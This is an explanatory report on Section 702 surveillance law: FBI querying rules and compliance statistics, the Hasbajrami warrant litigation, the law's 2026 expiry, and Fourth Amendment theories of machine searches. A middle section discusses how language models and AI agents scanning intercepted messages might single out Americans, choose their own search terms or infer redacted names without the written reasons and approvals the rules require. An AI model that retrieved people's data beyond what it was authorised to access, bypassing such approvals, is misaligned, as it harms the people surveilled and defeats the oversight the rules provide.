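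A confidence setting that works for one model may fail for another. In Wen and Li's tests, names that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked "very high" confidence were right 97% of the time, but those it marked "high" were right only 44%. With web search turned off, DeepSeek-V4 Flash became more confident and less accurate, and the share of its "very high" answers that were right fell from 99% to 55%. An agency that changed its model, or moved it to a network with no internet access, would have to measure the errors again.

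The 99% accuracy in the example is an assumption, because none of these experiments tested a search for rare messages in an intelligence store. An agency could fairly easily estimate how many flagged messages are false alarms by having people read a sample of them. Estimating how many important messages the model misses is much harder. If one message in 100,000 matters, a random sample would need about ten million messages to include 100 that do, and one person would need decades to read them.

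## Does searching data already held under Section 702 need its own justification?

An analyst needs a reason for every query of Section 702 data, whether it concerns an American or a foreigner. The dispute is over who must approve the reason when the query concerns an American. At the FBI, a supervisor or a lawyer usually does. A federal trial court in New York has held that these queries normally require a warrant from a judge, but the FISC disagrees. Congress could require a warrant by statute, but it let the law expire in June 2026 without settling the question.

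### How a message gets into the store

The FISC approves certifications each year, and each one covers one kind of foreign intelligence. The current four cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, the international drug trade. They come with the querying and minimization procedures, as well as targeting procedures for choosing whom to watch.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sometimes rejects the rules that agencies propose for handling Section 702 data. In February 2025 it rejected the first NSA and CIA rules for drug data, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it relates to a threat such as drug trafficking, but information about an American must be necessary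 for protecting the country against that threat. The court expected the agencies to collect a good deal of information about Americans' drug crimes that would fail this stricter test, and the draft rules did not make clear what staff could do with it. The court approved revised rules in April.

Once the court has approved the procedures, analysts choose the targets themselves. For each email address or phone number, they must explain in writing why they believe the user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have or receive intelligence of an approved kind. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, shows that the number of targets rose 30% in two years, to about 350,000 in 2025. The office counts two addresses as two targets unless it knows that the same person uses both, so the real number may be lower.

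Agencies may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages. They also may not deliberately collect messages that only mention a target. So officers watching the classmate in Istanbul would get the Ohio engineer's emails to the classmate, but not those to a sister in Cleveland. In 2014 the oversight board concluded that these limits would make the programme a poor tool for spying on political activists at home. The limits give less protection to a journalist or aid worker who writes to dozens of targets.

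The NSA and the FBI collect the data, and the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) receive parts of it. With narrow exceptions, the FBI may put raw messages into its own systems only if the target is relevant to one of its full national security investigations. In 2025, the FBI received data from about 3% of targets (roughly 10,600) under this rule.

### What an analyst must show before searching

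Under the agencies' procedures, an analyst who runs a query must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the query will find some, and design it to return little else. There are a few exceptions, such as for training and system tests.

Suppose the CIA tells the FBI that the classmate has been asking American contacts for turbine designs. An analyst could then probably search for the engineer's name. A search for every message containing the word "work" would be far too broad, and an analyst who was only curious about the engineer's divorce would have no foreign-intelligence purpose.

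The FBI has had extra rules, listed by the Congressional Research Service, since Congress last renewed the law in 2024. Staff must take training every year and must actively choose to include Section 702 data in a search, which FBI systems once included by default. They must write down the facts that justify a US-person query. They also need approval from a supervisor or lawyer unless they reasonably believe the query could help with a threat to life. Searches for elected officials, political candidates or journalists need approval from the FBI's deputy director. The Justice Department then audits every US-person query.

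Congress also banned FBI queries meant solely to find evidence of a crime, except where someone faces a threat of death or serious injury or the government has a legal duty to produce evidence. But an analyst who comes across evidence of a crime while looking for foreign intelligence can still keep it and pass it to law enforcement.

### The FBI's record

These rules followed years of misuse. In the early 2020s, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that didn't meet the legal standard, according to the online encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They looked up Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, donors to a congressional campaign, journalists and crime victims.

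The number of US-person search terms the FBI uses has since fallen steeply.

| Year | FBI | NSA, CIA and NCTC together |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 3,755 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The FBI's figures cover years that run from December to November. They count distinct search terms, so looking up one email address 20 times counts once, while looking up one person's name, passport number and two email addresses counts as four. The other three agencies now use slightly more US-person terms than the FBI, although most of the 2024 querying rules don't apply to them. The FBI's total is 87% lower than in 2023, but its queries about politicians, journalists, religious organisations and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

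Justice Department auditors found that 98.66% of the FBI's US-person queries followed the rules in the first year after the 2024 law. At recent volumes, the other 1.34% would be about 75 to 100 improper queries a year. According to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025), the department's inspector general attributed most of the errors to administrative mistakes such as typos.

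But auditors can only check the queries that the FBI identifies. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress in January that the FBI had failed to track all of its searches and that the true number might be much higher. PCLOB's staff conclude that a filter tool the FBI used to have probably added little risk, because its results largely overlapped with those of an earlier query. In April the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) cited a new FISC opinion as evidence that FBI violations were continuing.

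Critics also question the PCLOB report's independence. The board normally has five members and needs three for a quorum, but it had only one when the staff published the report, so no quorum voted on it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union who said the board was no longer the independent body Congress had designed. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the programme, complained that the report left out a secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy, according to the Cato Institute (2026). The board's classified 2023 annex had covered that interpretation. The intelligence agencies publish the query counts separately, so the counts don't depend on the board, but its judgement that the reforms are working deserves more caution.

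Even a perfect compliance rate would leave the constitutional question open, because it would show only that FBI staff had followed the FBI's rules, which do not require probable cause.

### Are there now too few searches?

The same report warns that the FBI may have become too cautious. Justice Department officials suggested that staff might avoid legitimate queries because the forms and approvals take time, because they are tired of audits, or because they fear punishment for an honest mistake. If an agent doesn't look up a name, the FBI could miss a warning already in its files.

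In an example PCLOB gives, US-person queries helped investigators keep up with an American suspect who switched from one messaging platform to another. The suspect had picked out infrastructure sites in the United States for a possible attack, and the FBI stopped the suspect in 2023, less than a month after first identifying them. The board's staff also point out that 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained NSA reporting from Section 702. That is good evidence of the programme's value but little evidence of the value of US-person queries, because most of the intelligence could have come from watching foreigners.

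The evidence that the FBI now runs too few queries is thin. Neither the Justice Department nor the FBI has systematically studied why the number fell from 57,094 to 5,518, and the inspector general's witnesses relied mostly on anecdotes. Staff may have stopped running thousands of pointless searches, stopped running useful ones, or both.

Justice Department officials have heard that some FBI staff now read through Section 702 messages by hand to avoid running a query. The requirements for approval and a written reason apply to queries, so someone who opens messages one after another may not have to meet them. A language model can read far more messages this way than a person can.

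### A query as a search of its own

The main court case began in September 2011, when the authorities arrested Hasbajrami as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He was a lawful permanent resident and therefore a US person. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government later revealed that some of its evidence was derived from warrantless Section 702 surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), he then withdrew his plea and challenged the evidence, lost, and pleaded guilty again while keeping his right to appeal.

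In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which includes New York, found the collection lawful. It said agents who are properly collecting a foreigner's email don't need a warrant for Americans' messages that turn up in it. But the court treated a later search of the stored messages for a particular American as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, and said that search had to be reasonable in its own right.

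The judges drew partly on *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully take a phone during an arrest still generally need a warrant to search it. They also worried that storing so many messages for later use made the programme "look more like a dragnet", and that queries without limits would resemble the general warrants that once let British officers search wherever they liked. They saw a gap in the statute too, because it forbids agencies to target an American when collecting messages, but agencies can use a query to pick out an American afterwards, when they already know whom they are investigating.

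The Second Circuit stopped short of requiring a warrant. It thought the answer could depend on who was searching which database, since an FBI agent checking the bureau's own files is doing something close to ordinary police work. The judges knew too little about the queries to decide, so they sent the case back to the trial court.

In a decision reached in December 2024 and released early in 2025, the trial court held that querying Section 702 data for an American requires a warrant unless an exception applies. The court reasoned that law enforcement could otherwise build a library of Americans' messages and search it whenever it liked.

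The government relied on the foreign intelligence exception, which requires a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and a high probability that getting a warrant would hinder officials in collecting urgent information. The court accepted that the purpose was national security. But agents had run the queries over many months, and the government couldn't explain what harm seeking a warrant would have done.

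The court still let prosecutors use the evidence against Hasbajrami because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in 2011, long before they could have known that they needed a warrant. He appealed, and the case was before the Second Circuit for a second time in March 2026. If the appeals court agrees that a warrant was required, agents who search without one in future will find it harder to argue that they didn't know they needed it.

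### The programme as a whole

The FISC instead assesses the programme as a whole, asking whether the targeting, querying and minimization procedures together make it reasonable. In 2024 it held that they did and that US-person queries therefore needed no warrant. According to CSIS, the FISC has ruled four times that an FBI query is not a separate Fourth Amendment event.

In April 2024 the court applied this reasoning to the fall in FBI queries, which it called "striking", and said the decline meant that the FBI's practices as a whole intruded less on Americans' privacy than before. That is a sensible way to judge a programme, but it does not reduce the intrusion on the engineer, whose email an analyst reads in full whether the FBI runs 5,000 or 50,000 other queries that year.

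The FISC has some advantages over the trial court in New York. It sees every reported violation from all four agencies and can order changes for everyone, whereas the New York court saw a handful of searches from 2011, before the current rules existed. But the FISC hears mainly from the government. Although it appoints outside lawyers to argue the other side in the yearly reviews, the people whose messages are stored never appear before it.

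Other courts rarely get the chance to disagree, because a defendant can't challenge surveillance without knowing about it. In 2025 the government told defendants in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain kinds of FISA evidence, up from two in 2024.

The two lines of cases could coexist for years. If the Second Circuit upheld the warrant requirement, the FISC could keep approving procedures that don't require a warrant, and a trial judge in New York could then throw out evidence that an agent in Washington had found by following those procedures exactly.

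### What a judge would add

The strongest reason to require a warrant is that nobody checks at collection whether there are grounds to read the engineer's mail. The query is the first time an official singles out the engineer, and if no judge is involved then, one may never be. Goitein argues that warrantless queries defeat both the original purpose of Section 702 and basic Fourth Amendment principles. An agency that wanted to wiretap the engineer from the start would have needed a court order.

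Supporters of the present system reply that the government already lawfully holds the email and that a query collects nothing new. They argue that the comparison with *Riley* is weaker than it looks, because police who seize a phone haven't yet obtained access to its contents, whereas the government intercepts an email in order to read it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that the Fourth Amendment doesn't require a warrant when the government is genuinely looking for foreign intelligence and has designed the search to find it.

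A query can also reduce intrusion. An analyst who searches for a name sees far fewer messages than one who browses, and a search with no results may clear somebody who shares a suspect's name. This argument is persuasive when the analyst would otherwise have read everything. But when there are too many messages for people to read, probably nobody would have opened the engineer's email without a search.

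The practical objection is that, according to officials, a US-person query is often the first step in checking a tip, when they don't yet have probable cause. The CIA's report about turbine designs is probably specific enough to satisfy the querying procedures, but it doesn't show that the engineer has done anything wrong, and a judge would probably refuse a warrant. The engineer may not even have answered the classmate's questions. In the government's view, the FBI needs to run the query to find out, while critics would say it shouldn't be able to with so little evidence against the engineer.

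Some queries are also meant to help the person they concern, for example when foreign hackers have broken into a company's email. The FBI recorded 786 of these protective search terms in 2025, compared with 3,934 for targets or subjects of its investigations. It began keeping both counts only in January of that year, a month into its reporting period. Even so, a large share of its queries concern people it is already investigating, and in some of those cases it may have enough evidence to ask a judge for approval.

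The New York ruling might also change less than it appears to. Some commentators think the government could easily claim urgency in later cases and so rely on the foreign intelligence exception. Even a strict warrant rule would protect only Americans, so the FBI could still search for the classmate in Istanbul without a warrant.

### An expired law and a live database

Congress had to renew Section 702 by 20 April 2026, extended the deadline to 12 June, and missed that one too. Seven Republican senators had voted to block debate on a bipartisan renewal (Bullis, 2026, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*). Many Democrats then turned against renewal when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political ally, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers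 Before New Congress*).

Collection can continue under the existing court orders until 17 March 2027. In November the country's top intelligence officials and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to restore it before January, when a new Congress takes office with Democrats in control of both chambers. Wyden opposes any renewal before then without major reforms, and told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close.

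More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose adding a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill without proper debate. They want a court order before officials search for Americans' private communications, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* explains. Three bills in the current Congress would require a warrant for access to Americans' information, and another would renew the law unchanged. On 18 November House and Senate negotiators were still working on the defence bill, and it wasn't settled whether the renewal would be in it.

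If Congress passes nothing by March, the government will also have to decide what to do with the messages it already holds. The Congressional Research Service expects that agencies would probably need individual court orders to search them for information about Americans. That could give reformers something close to the warrant rule they have sought for years, without a vote in Congress.

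## When a model reads Section 702 data, has anyone made a query?

Under rules that the FISC approved for the NSA in 2023, a machine can read and label every stored message without this counting as a query. It probably does count as a query once the machine shows messages to a person or acts on what it found. But the extra rules for US-person queries apply only when a search term identifies an American, and a model can find the Ohio engineer without such a term.

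The statute defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" communications of or about Americans, and the agencies apply almost the same wording to all the data collected under Section 702. Congress didn't specify whether a person must choose the terms, whether the terms must appear in the messages, or whether a message counts as retrieved when only a machine receives it. These questions didn't matter much when a query meant an analyst typing in a name or an email address.

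### Four ways to find the engineer

Suppose an FBI analyst wants to know who might be giving turbine designs to the classmate in Istanbul. The analyst could type the engineer's name, search by meaning, ask a model to list everyone who fits a description, or send an AI agent to investigate.

| Method | What the log would contain | Who would give the reason | Does anyone enter an American's name? |
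|---|---|---|---|
| Typed name | The name, marked as a US-person term | The analyst, usually with a supervisor's or lawyer's approval | Yes |
| Search by meaning | The phrase the analyst typed | The analyst, usually without approval | No |
| Prompt describing a kind of person | The prompt, if the system treats it as a query | The analyst, if anyone | No, though names may appear in the answer |
| Agent | The instruction, and each search if the system records them | The analyst for the instruction; unclear for the later searches | The analyst doesn't, but the agent may |

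Only the first row follows directly from the published rules. The others apply those rules by analogy.

Searching for a typed name is a query under any interpretation. When a search term refers to an American, the FBI must also record that fact, and its staff sometimes make mistakes in these records. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), in December 2024 the government reported 2,275 US-person queries by the FBI. It also reported 56 queries wrongly recorded as not being about an American and 261 wrongly recorded as being about one, although 113 of those 261 were deliberate entries for system updates and tests.

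A search by meaning is almost certainly a query too. If the analyst types "people who design power-station parts and need money" and gets the engineer's email, the analyst has used terms to retrieve it, even if the email contains none of those words. But a query must also be likely to find foreign intelligence and return little else, and a search by meaning is less likely to meet that requirement. It normally returns the closest messages even when none are relevant, whereas a search for a name returns nothing if the name isn't there, so the analyst can't easily predict whose email a search by meaning will return.

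A prompt is harder to classify. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives the example of asking a model who is organising a protest. The model can identify someone whose messages never contain the word "protest", even though nobody has entered that person's name or address. If the model reads every stored message whatever the prompt, an agency lawyer could argue that no search term retrieved anything. On that argument, the model has only browsed the messages, as some FBI staff reportedly do by hand to avoid running queries.

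The words of the prompt are better read as terms, because they determine which messages the analyst sees. The amendment the House Rules Committee posted in April would have removed the doubt.

An agent's searches fit the statutory definition of a query, because each one uses a term to retrieve messages. The difficulty is that the agent runs many searches and picks the terms itself. An agent looking for the classmate's source might begin with the word "turbine", find the engineer's email, and then search for the engineer's name, employer and travel plans. At the FBI, a search for the engineer by name would normally need a written factual justification and someone's approval. The agent would have to stop and wait for that approval, or someone would have to approve searches for people by name before anyone had identified them.

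The nearest precedent is the FBI's batch job, which runs many queries at once and needs a lawyer's approval except in an emergency. Batch jobs have become rare. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court listed 51 approved jobs for March to May 2022 and five for September to November 2024. A lawyer can read the list of terms before approving a batch job, but an AI agent chooses its terms as it works.

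All these rules concern raw messages, so a model that reads finished intelligence reports makes no query under them, even if it works out who an American is. Reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, and the agency logs its decision. Just Security argues that a model could infer the name from a set of reports and leave no obvious record. The evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of data, but it makes the argument plausible, since models have already named the interviewees in some redacted interviews.

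### What the court has let machines do

In 2023 the NSA redefined "processing" and excluded it from "query". *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, sets out the new wording. Processing covers any step needed to make data intelligible, and any "machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" it. A step is not processing if it presents information for a person to inspect, or if the machine, without human inspection, produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

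The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives labelling and indexing as examples in its *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*. ODNI explains that analysts often couldn't query the data until a machine had processed it, which is certainly true of an ordinary index.

The FISC accepted the NSA's exclusion for processing, although the statute contains none, because it regarded retrieval as the core of a query. It reasoned that putting data into a searchable form has little effect on an American's privacy until someone sees or uses the information. The court didn't need to settle whether a machine can invade privacy merely by reading. But it recognised that a machine could harm people without any human reading their messages, for example by adding an American to a no-fly list, so actions like that stayed within the querying and minimization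 rules.

The court applied the same reasoning to a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from a large pool of raw data, and held that building them was not a query. Analysts still had to run ordinary queries to see anything in the smaller datasets, which were also less likely than the pool to contain information about Americans. The court thought processing might even improve privacy.

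This reasoning works well for a label such as "English" but less well for "recently divorced, works with turbine designs", which fits the definition just as easily. An analyst needs a reason to search for that label, but no one needed a reason to have the model draw similar conclusions about everyone in the store beforehand.

Labels can also have effects before anyone searches for them. The FBI had a system whose standing alerts automatically marked items. Its deletion software could treat any marked item as reviewed by a person and keep it beyond the usual five years. One alert was supposed to mark empty items but sometimes marked emails that had information in their headers. The FBI switched it off in October 2024 and can't tell which marks came from automated alerts. In its 2025 opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that such alerts had potentially involved queries,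 but thought this one had probably done little harm because it affected so little data. If a model labelled the whole store, the same mistake could affect far more data.

In April 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that mines Section 702 data as it arrives. As *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains, analysts can include the tool when they run a query, and it then returns only information related to the query's terms. The CIA's 2019 querying procedures have no exclusion for processing, so the court extended its reasoning about the NSA to the CIA tool. ODNI (2024) describes the tool as a more efficient way to process data "in a manner that does not involve a query". The government redacted how it works, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications* quotes only its purpose, "to help CIA personnel review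 large volumes of information efficiently".

Together, the two rulings probably allow an agency to compute an embedding for every message on the day it arrives, without a reason to process any particular message. The check applies later, when an analyst types a query.

The limits of "affirmative use" are less certain. Putting someone on a no-fly list clearly counts, but it is harder to say whether it counts when a model moves the engineer's email to the top of a list that an analyst will open next week.

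An action can also fall outside both definitions. An action that shows information to a person can't be processing, and it is a query only if it uses terms to retrieve something. If the court decided that a prompt contained no terms, giving the analyst the model's answer would be neither. The querying rules wouldn't apply, and only the minimization rules would limit what the analyst did next.

### Does a person have to start every query?

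*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that the court has in effect barred fully automated queries. Every query must have a reason, based on facts, before the search begins. According to the note, current AI systems probably can't supply one without first looking at the protected data. On this reading, a model may prepare the database for searching, but a human analyst must start any search that retrieves information from it.

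That goes further than the rulings do. In 2025, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court discussed an NSA system that could automatically search Section 702 data for identifiers the agency was tracking under Executive Order 12333. The order governs much American surveillance abroad and defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. Analysts could use the identifiers without confirming that the searches met the querying standard.

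The court had told the government to consider suspending the practice. The government replied that suspending it "would significantly degrade NSA's ability to produce a complete SIGINT product" (a complete report based on intercepted signals). The government later concluded that the searches complied, because internal policies kept the NSA's tracking close to FISA's definition. The court thought the government hadn't fully supported this conclusion and required more information. But the court approached the automated searches as queries that had to meet the standard, which suggests that automation alone doesn't make a query unlawful.

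The note's doubts about AI systems are also less convincing now that agents can carry out long investigations. A model could draft a reason for a query from material outside the database, such as the CIA's tip about turbine designs. Just Security warns that models could write so many foreign-intelligence justifications for keeping data that an official's signature would mean little. The same could happen with reasons for queries, since an official who approved thousands a day couldn't check many of them.

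The note's argument is stronger for FBI queries that use an American's name, because the approval rules require a person's judgement. An AI agent couldn't satisfy those rules for each new name unless the court let one approval cover a whole chain of searches.

Automated queries therefore seem possible under the present rules if a person gives a good enough reason beforehand. The court hasn't publicly decided how many searches one reason can cover. This matters for an agent because a sensible reason to investigate the classmate may not justify searching for the fortieth American the agent comes across.

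### What is known about AI use

The public evidence that agencies run language models on Section 702 data is indirect. The FISC's opinions show that the NSA and CIA use automated tools on the data. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers that these tools probably resemble a search engine with a language model built in, for three reasons. The tools prepare data in advance and return it when an analyst asks, leaked and redacted documents show similar features in other NSA tools, and intelligence agencies are reportedly investing heavily in language models.

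Older software could also have done all of this. The court approved the NSA's new procedures in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the system it reviewed may well have used earlier techniques.

The evidence for military and intelligence use of AI in general is stronger. The note cites 2025 Defense Department contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI, the clearance of Anthropic's Claude for classified information, and reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. None of these shows that a model has read the engineer's email. Just Security points out that any FISC analysis of AI in the programme remains classified. The American Civil Liberties Union has sued the NSA for information about its AI tools, which the agency had kept secret, according to the news site Common Dreams.

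An exemption in the NSA's minimization procedures (2023) could become important if agencies build their own models. The procedures don't restrict activities necessary to "create, test, or conduct technical maintenance of" systems that process or store Section 702 data. Training a model on the collected messages might count as creating such a system, and a model can memorise parts of its training text. The exemption clearly makes sense for a technician testing a database, but it would be much more troubling if it let a model memorise Americans' messages and then answer questions about them without retrieving anything from the store.

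### The FBI's participants filter

The definition of "query" has already been tested once in practice, on a tool much simpler than a language model. An FBI system let staff select a case file or a target's account, see a list of the people who had communicated with the target and how often each appeared, and click on one to read that person's messages. An analyst looking at the classmate's account could have opened the engineer's messages without typing a name.

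If the click only sorted messages that the analyst had already retrieved, it wasn't a new query. In September 2024 the court ordered the government to report whether it was one. The following February, the Justice Department reported that selecting a participant ran a query of the raw data, with that person's account as the search term. The FBI turned the filter off at the department's direction and promised to notify the court if it turned it back on. The department didn't have the historical data to determine whether the earlier searches had followed the rules.

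The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described all this in its opinion of 18 March 2025, which approved the programme for another year. The opinion also includes an encouraging audit, in which only 31 of 4,732 US-person queries (0.66%) failed the querying standard. But the audit would probably have missed a query if someone clicked on the menu without knowing that this counted as one.

The government can cite the oversight board's staff, who saw little added risk in the filter. They have a point, because an analyst reading through the classmate's messages would eventually have reached the engineer's. But the menu made it easy to single out one American, and doing so is supposed to require the written reason and the approval.

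### The unreleased ruling of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the FISC issued an opinion about similar filters. The public knows of its contents only from press reports and the comments of people who have read it. According to the Brennan Center, newspapers reported that the FBI had been using another filter like the one it had turned off. The Center says the Justice Department seems to have approved its use. The NSA and CIA reportedly had such tools too.

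*Senators* (2026), an article on the website VPNLab, relays WIRED's report that the court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires, but still approved another year of surveillance. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the New York Times, reported that the agencies may no longer use filters to narrow search results to specific people who contact foreigners. The Times relied on a person familiar with the ruling, so the exact limits could differ. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who read the opinion in April, said it raised serious concerns about how the FBI was applying Section 702.

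The government has not made public its reasons for allowing the later filters, and the Justice Department didn't immediately respond to the Daily Caller News Foundation's request for comment. Its lawyers may have thought that these filters, unlike the first, only sorted what analysts had already retrieved. That would fit the government's general view of queries. A transparency report quoted by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL) calls a query a "basic analytic step" in reviewing data that agencies have lawfully collected. Narrowing a list of results could seem an even smaller step.

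The ruling could matter even more for language models than for menus. Suppose an analyst runs a proper query for the classmate, gives the results to a model and asks what the engineer wrote about turbines. The model retrieves no new messages from the store, but the question singles out an American among the results, much as the filter did. If a filter needs its own written reason and approval, the question would seem to need them too, even though an analyst could keep reading the same results without either.

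The government had 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify the opinion. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported eleven days after the deadline that the opinion was still secret. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation and the names of the responsible officials by 6 November. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misuse of the programme.

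Long delays aren't new. The court issued an opinion on 17 September 2024, and ODNI (2025) announced its release 227 days later, on 2 May 2025. The government published the March 2025 opinion after 178 days, just within the limit.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has sued ODNI to obtain the 2026 opinion, which EPIC says describes "major compliance problems". The opinion had been secret for more than 227 days when EPIC announced the suit, late in Congress's post-election session. EPIC calls the court's order the only legal document keeping the surveillance programme running. Congress may vote on restoring the law before the public can read the opinion.

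## Is anything searched if only a machine reads it?

Most legal scholars who have considered the question think a computer can't invade anyone's privacy by itself, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*. Under the human-observation test, a search occurs only when a person learns something private, and it covers only what that person learns. The FISC relied on a similar idea when it let NSA software label stored messages. But in 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that filtering a database of phone locations searches every account in it. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the disagreement, and the main cases on both sides involve simpler tools than an AI model that reads people's mail.

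### The argument and its two premises

If a search must expose private information to someone, and a computer program isn't someone, then a program that scans a million emails and shows nothing to anybody has not searched any of them.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued along these lines in the Washington Post in 2005, after the press revealed that the NSA was wiretapping without warrants. He wrote that a computer's sifting doesn't invade privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being. He argued that the sifting even protects people by keeping most private data away from intelligence officers.

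The Supreme Court gave the first premise some support in *United States v. Karo* (1984). Agents had arranged for a suspect to receive a can with a radio beeper hidden inside. The Court held that the handover was not a search, because the agents had not yet learned anything from the beeper. The search occurred later, when they used the beeper to learn that the can was inside a house.

But if the police left a recorder running in someone's bedroom for a month and never played the recording, most people would still feel spied on. Kerr offered a partial answer in *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data* (2010), arguing that copying data can be a seizure even if no person looks at it, as long as the copying interrupts the data's possession or transmission. The Fourth Amendment restricts seizures as well as searches, so on this view an agency could not freely copy everyone's email just because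 only machines handled it. This gives less protection to messages the government already lawfully holds, because the copying is already done.

The second premise can also support privacy. In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011), the law professor Matthew Tokson argued that people who give information only to a company's machines haven't exposed it to anybody, and so should keep their constitutional protection. The Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in a 1979 case about dialled phone numbers. Callers had once given those numbers to a human operator, and the Court declined to change the result "because the telephone company has decided to automate". A government that says scanning by its own software exposes nothing to anyone would have trouble arguing that people give up their privacy by letting a company's software handle their mail.

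### What the filter is set to reveal

Kerr's *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) applies the human-observation test to large databases. When officials run a filter through a database, a court could measure the search by the size of the database, the filter's setting or the list of matches. The choice can decide the case, because a limitless search is unconstitutional even with a warrant.

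Kerr would have courts look at the filter's setting and ask what it allows people to learn, including anything they can infer from the results. If the police ask Google which phones were within 150 metres of a bank, they learn about those phones. All they learn about any other phone is that it was somewhere else.

In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), filed in the *Chatrie* case, Kerr calls a digital filter "dumb" because it only checks each record for a match and reveals nothing about the records that don't match. Kerr also argues that the size of the database depends on how a company designs its network. If Google had filed its records by place instead of by user, the same request might have required checking only a few files, and the police would have learned the same thing.

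The setting is a better measure than the list because a judge can assess the setting before the scan begins. A police officer who asks which phones were at an abortion clinic is looking for something private, even if the list is empty. That fits the Supreme Court's statement in *Chatrie* that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds".

The theory is much harder to apply to a language model. Kerr's article discusses AI queries, but *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* reports that Kerr exempts them from the analysis because the technology is a black box, meaning that people can't readily explain its individual decisions. A circle on a map has an exact boundary, so anyone can say which records should match. The instruction "find people who may be planning an attack" has no exact criteria, so two models could name different people, and officials might be unable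 to say what either list revealed about those left off.

According to the note, courts can examine only the model's output, without examining how the model works. This works well for a plain statement about a named person, but less well for what officials could infer from the results, because those inferences depend on how the model made its choices.

Kerr also warns in his brief that a warrant for the contents of unknown people's accounts raises "very different constitutional concerns" from a warrant for locations. Investigators have already obtained something close to a contents warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation case in which a suspect told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025, federal authorities got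 a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt the previous April. The prompt is a very narrow filter, and a non-match would reveal almost nothing about a user, but a scan for it would have to run through other people's private conversations.

### 592 million accounts

In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit rejected the idea that a search is narrow if its results are narrow. A jury in Mississippi had convicted three men of robbery after investigators used a geofence warrant like the one in *Chatrie*. To comply with the warrant, Google searched the location histories of 592 million accounts, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The Impact and Future of the Fifth Circuit’s New Hard-Line Stance* (2024).

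The judges held that obtaining the records was a search, however small the area or short the period. They also held that the warrant was a general warrant, which the Fourth Amendment forbids, because Google had to go through "all 592 million individual accounts" to answer it, according to the opinion as quoted by Lawfare. As Welty explains in *Recent Developments Concerning Geofence Warrants*, it didn't matter to the court that the results might cover only a few users. The court still allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith.

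The police had also named no suspect. *Big Data Searches and the Future of Criminal Procedure* (Fan, 2024) identifies this as a reason people compare these warrants to the general warrants of the 1700s. Kerr replies that the Supreme Court has already allowed a search that starts with a crime and looks for a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), it approved a warrant to search a student newspaper's office for photographs that might identify violent protesters.

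In *United States v. Sealed*, a court relied on the ruling in *Smith* to refuse warrants for tower dumps (records of all the phones that used a particular cell tower), even though the police were investigating a violent gang. Taken literally, the same reasoning could also bar a request for one known suspect's records if the company had to check every account to find them.

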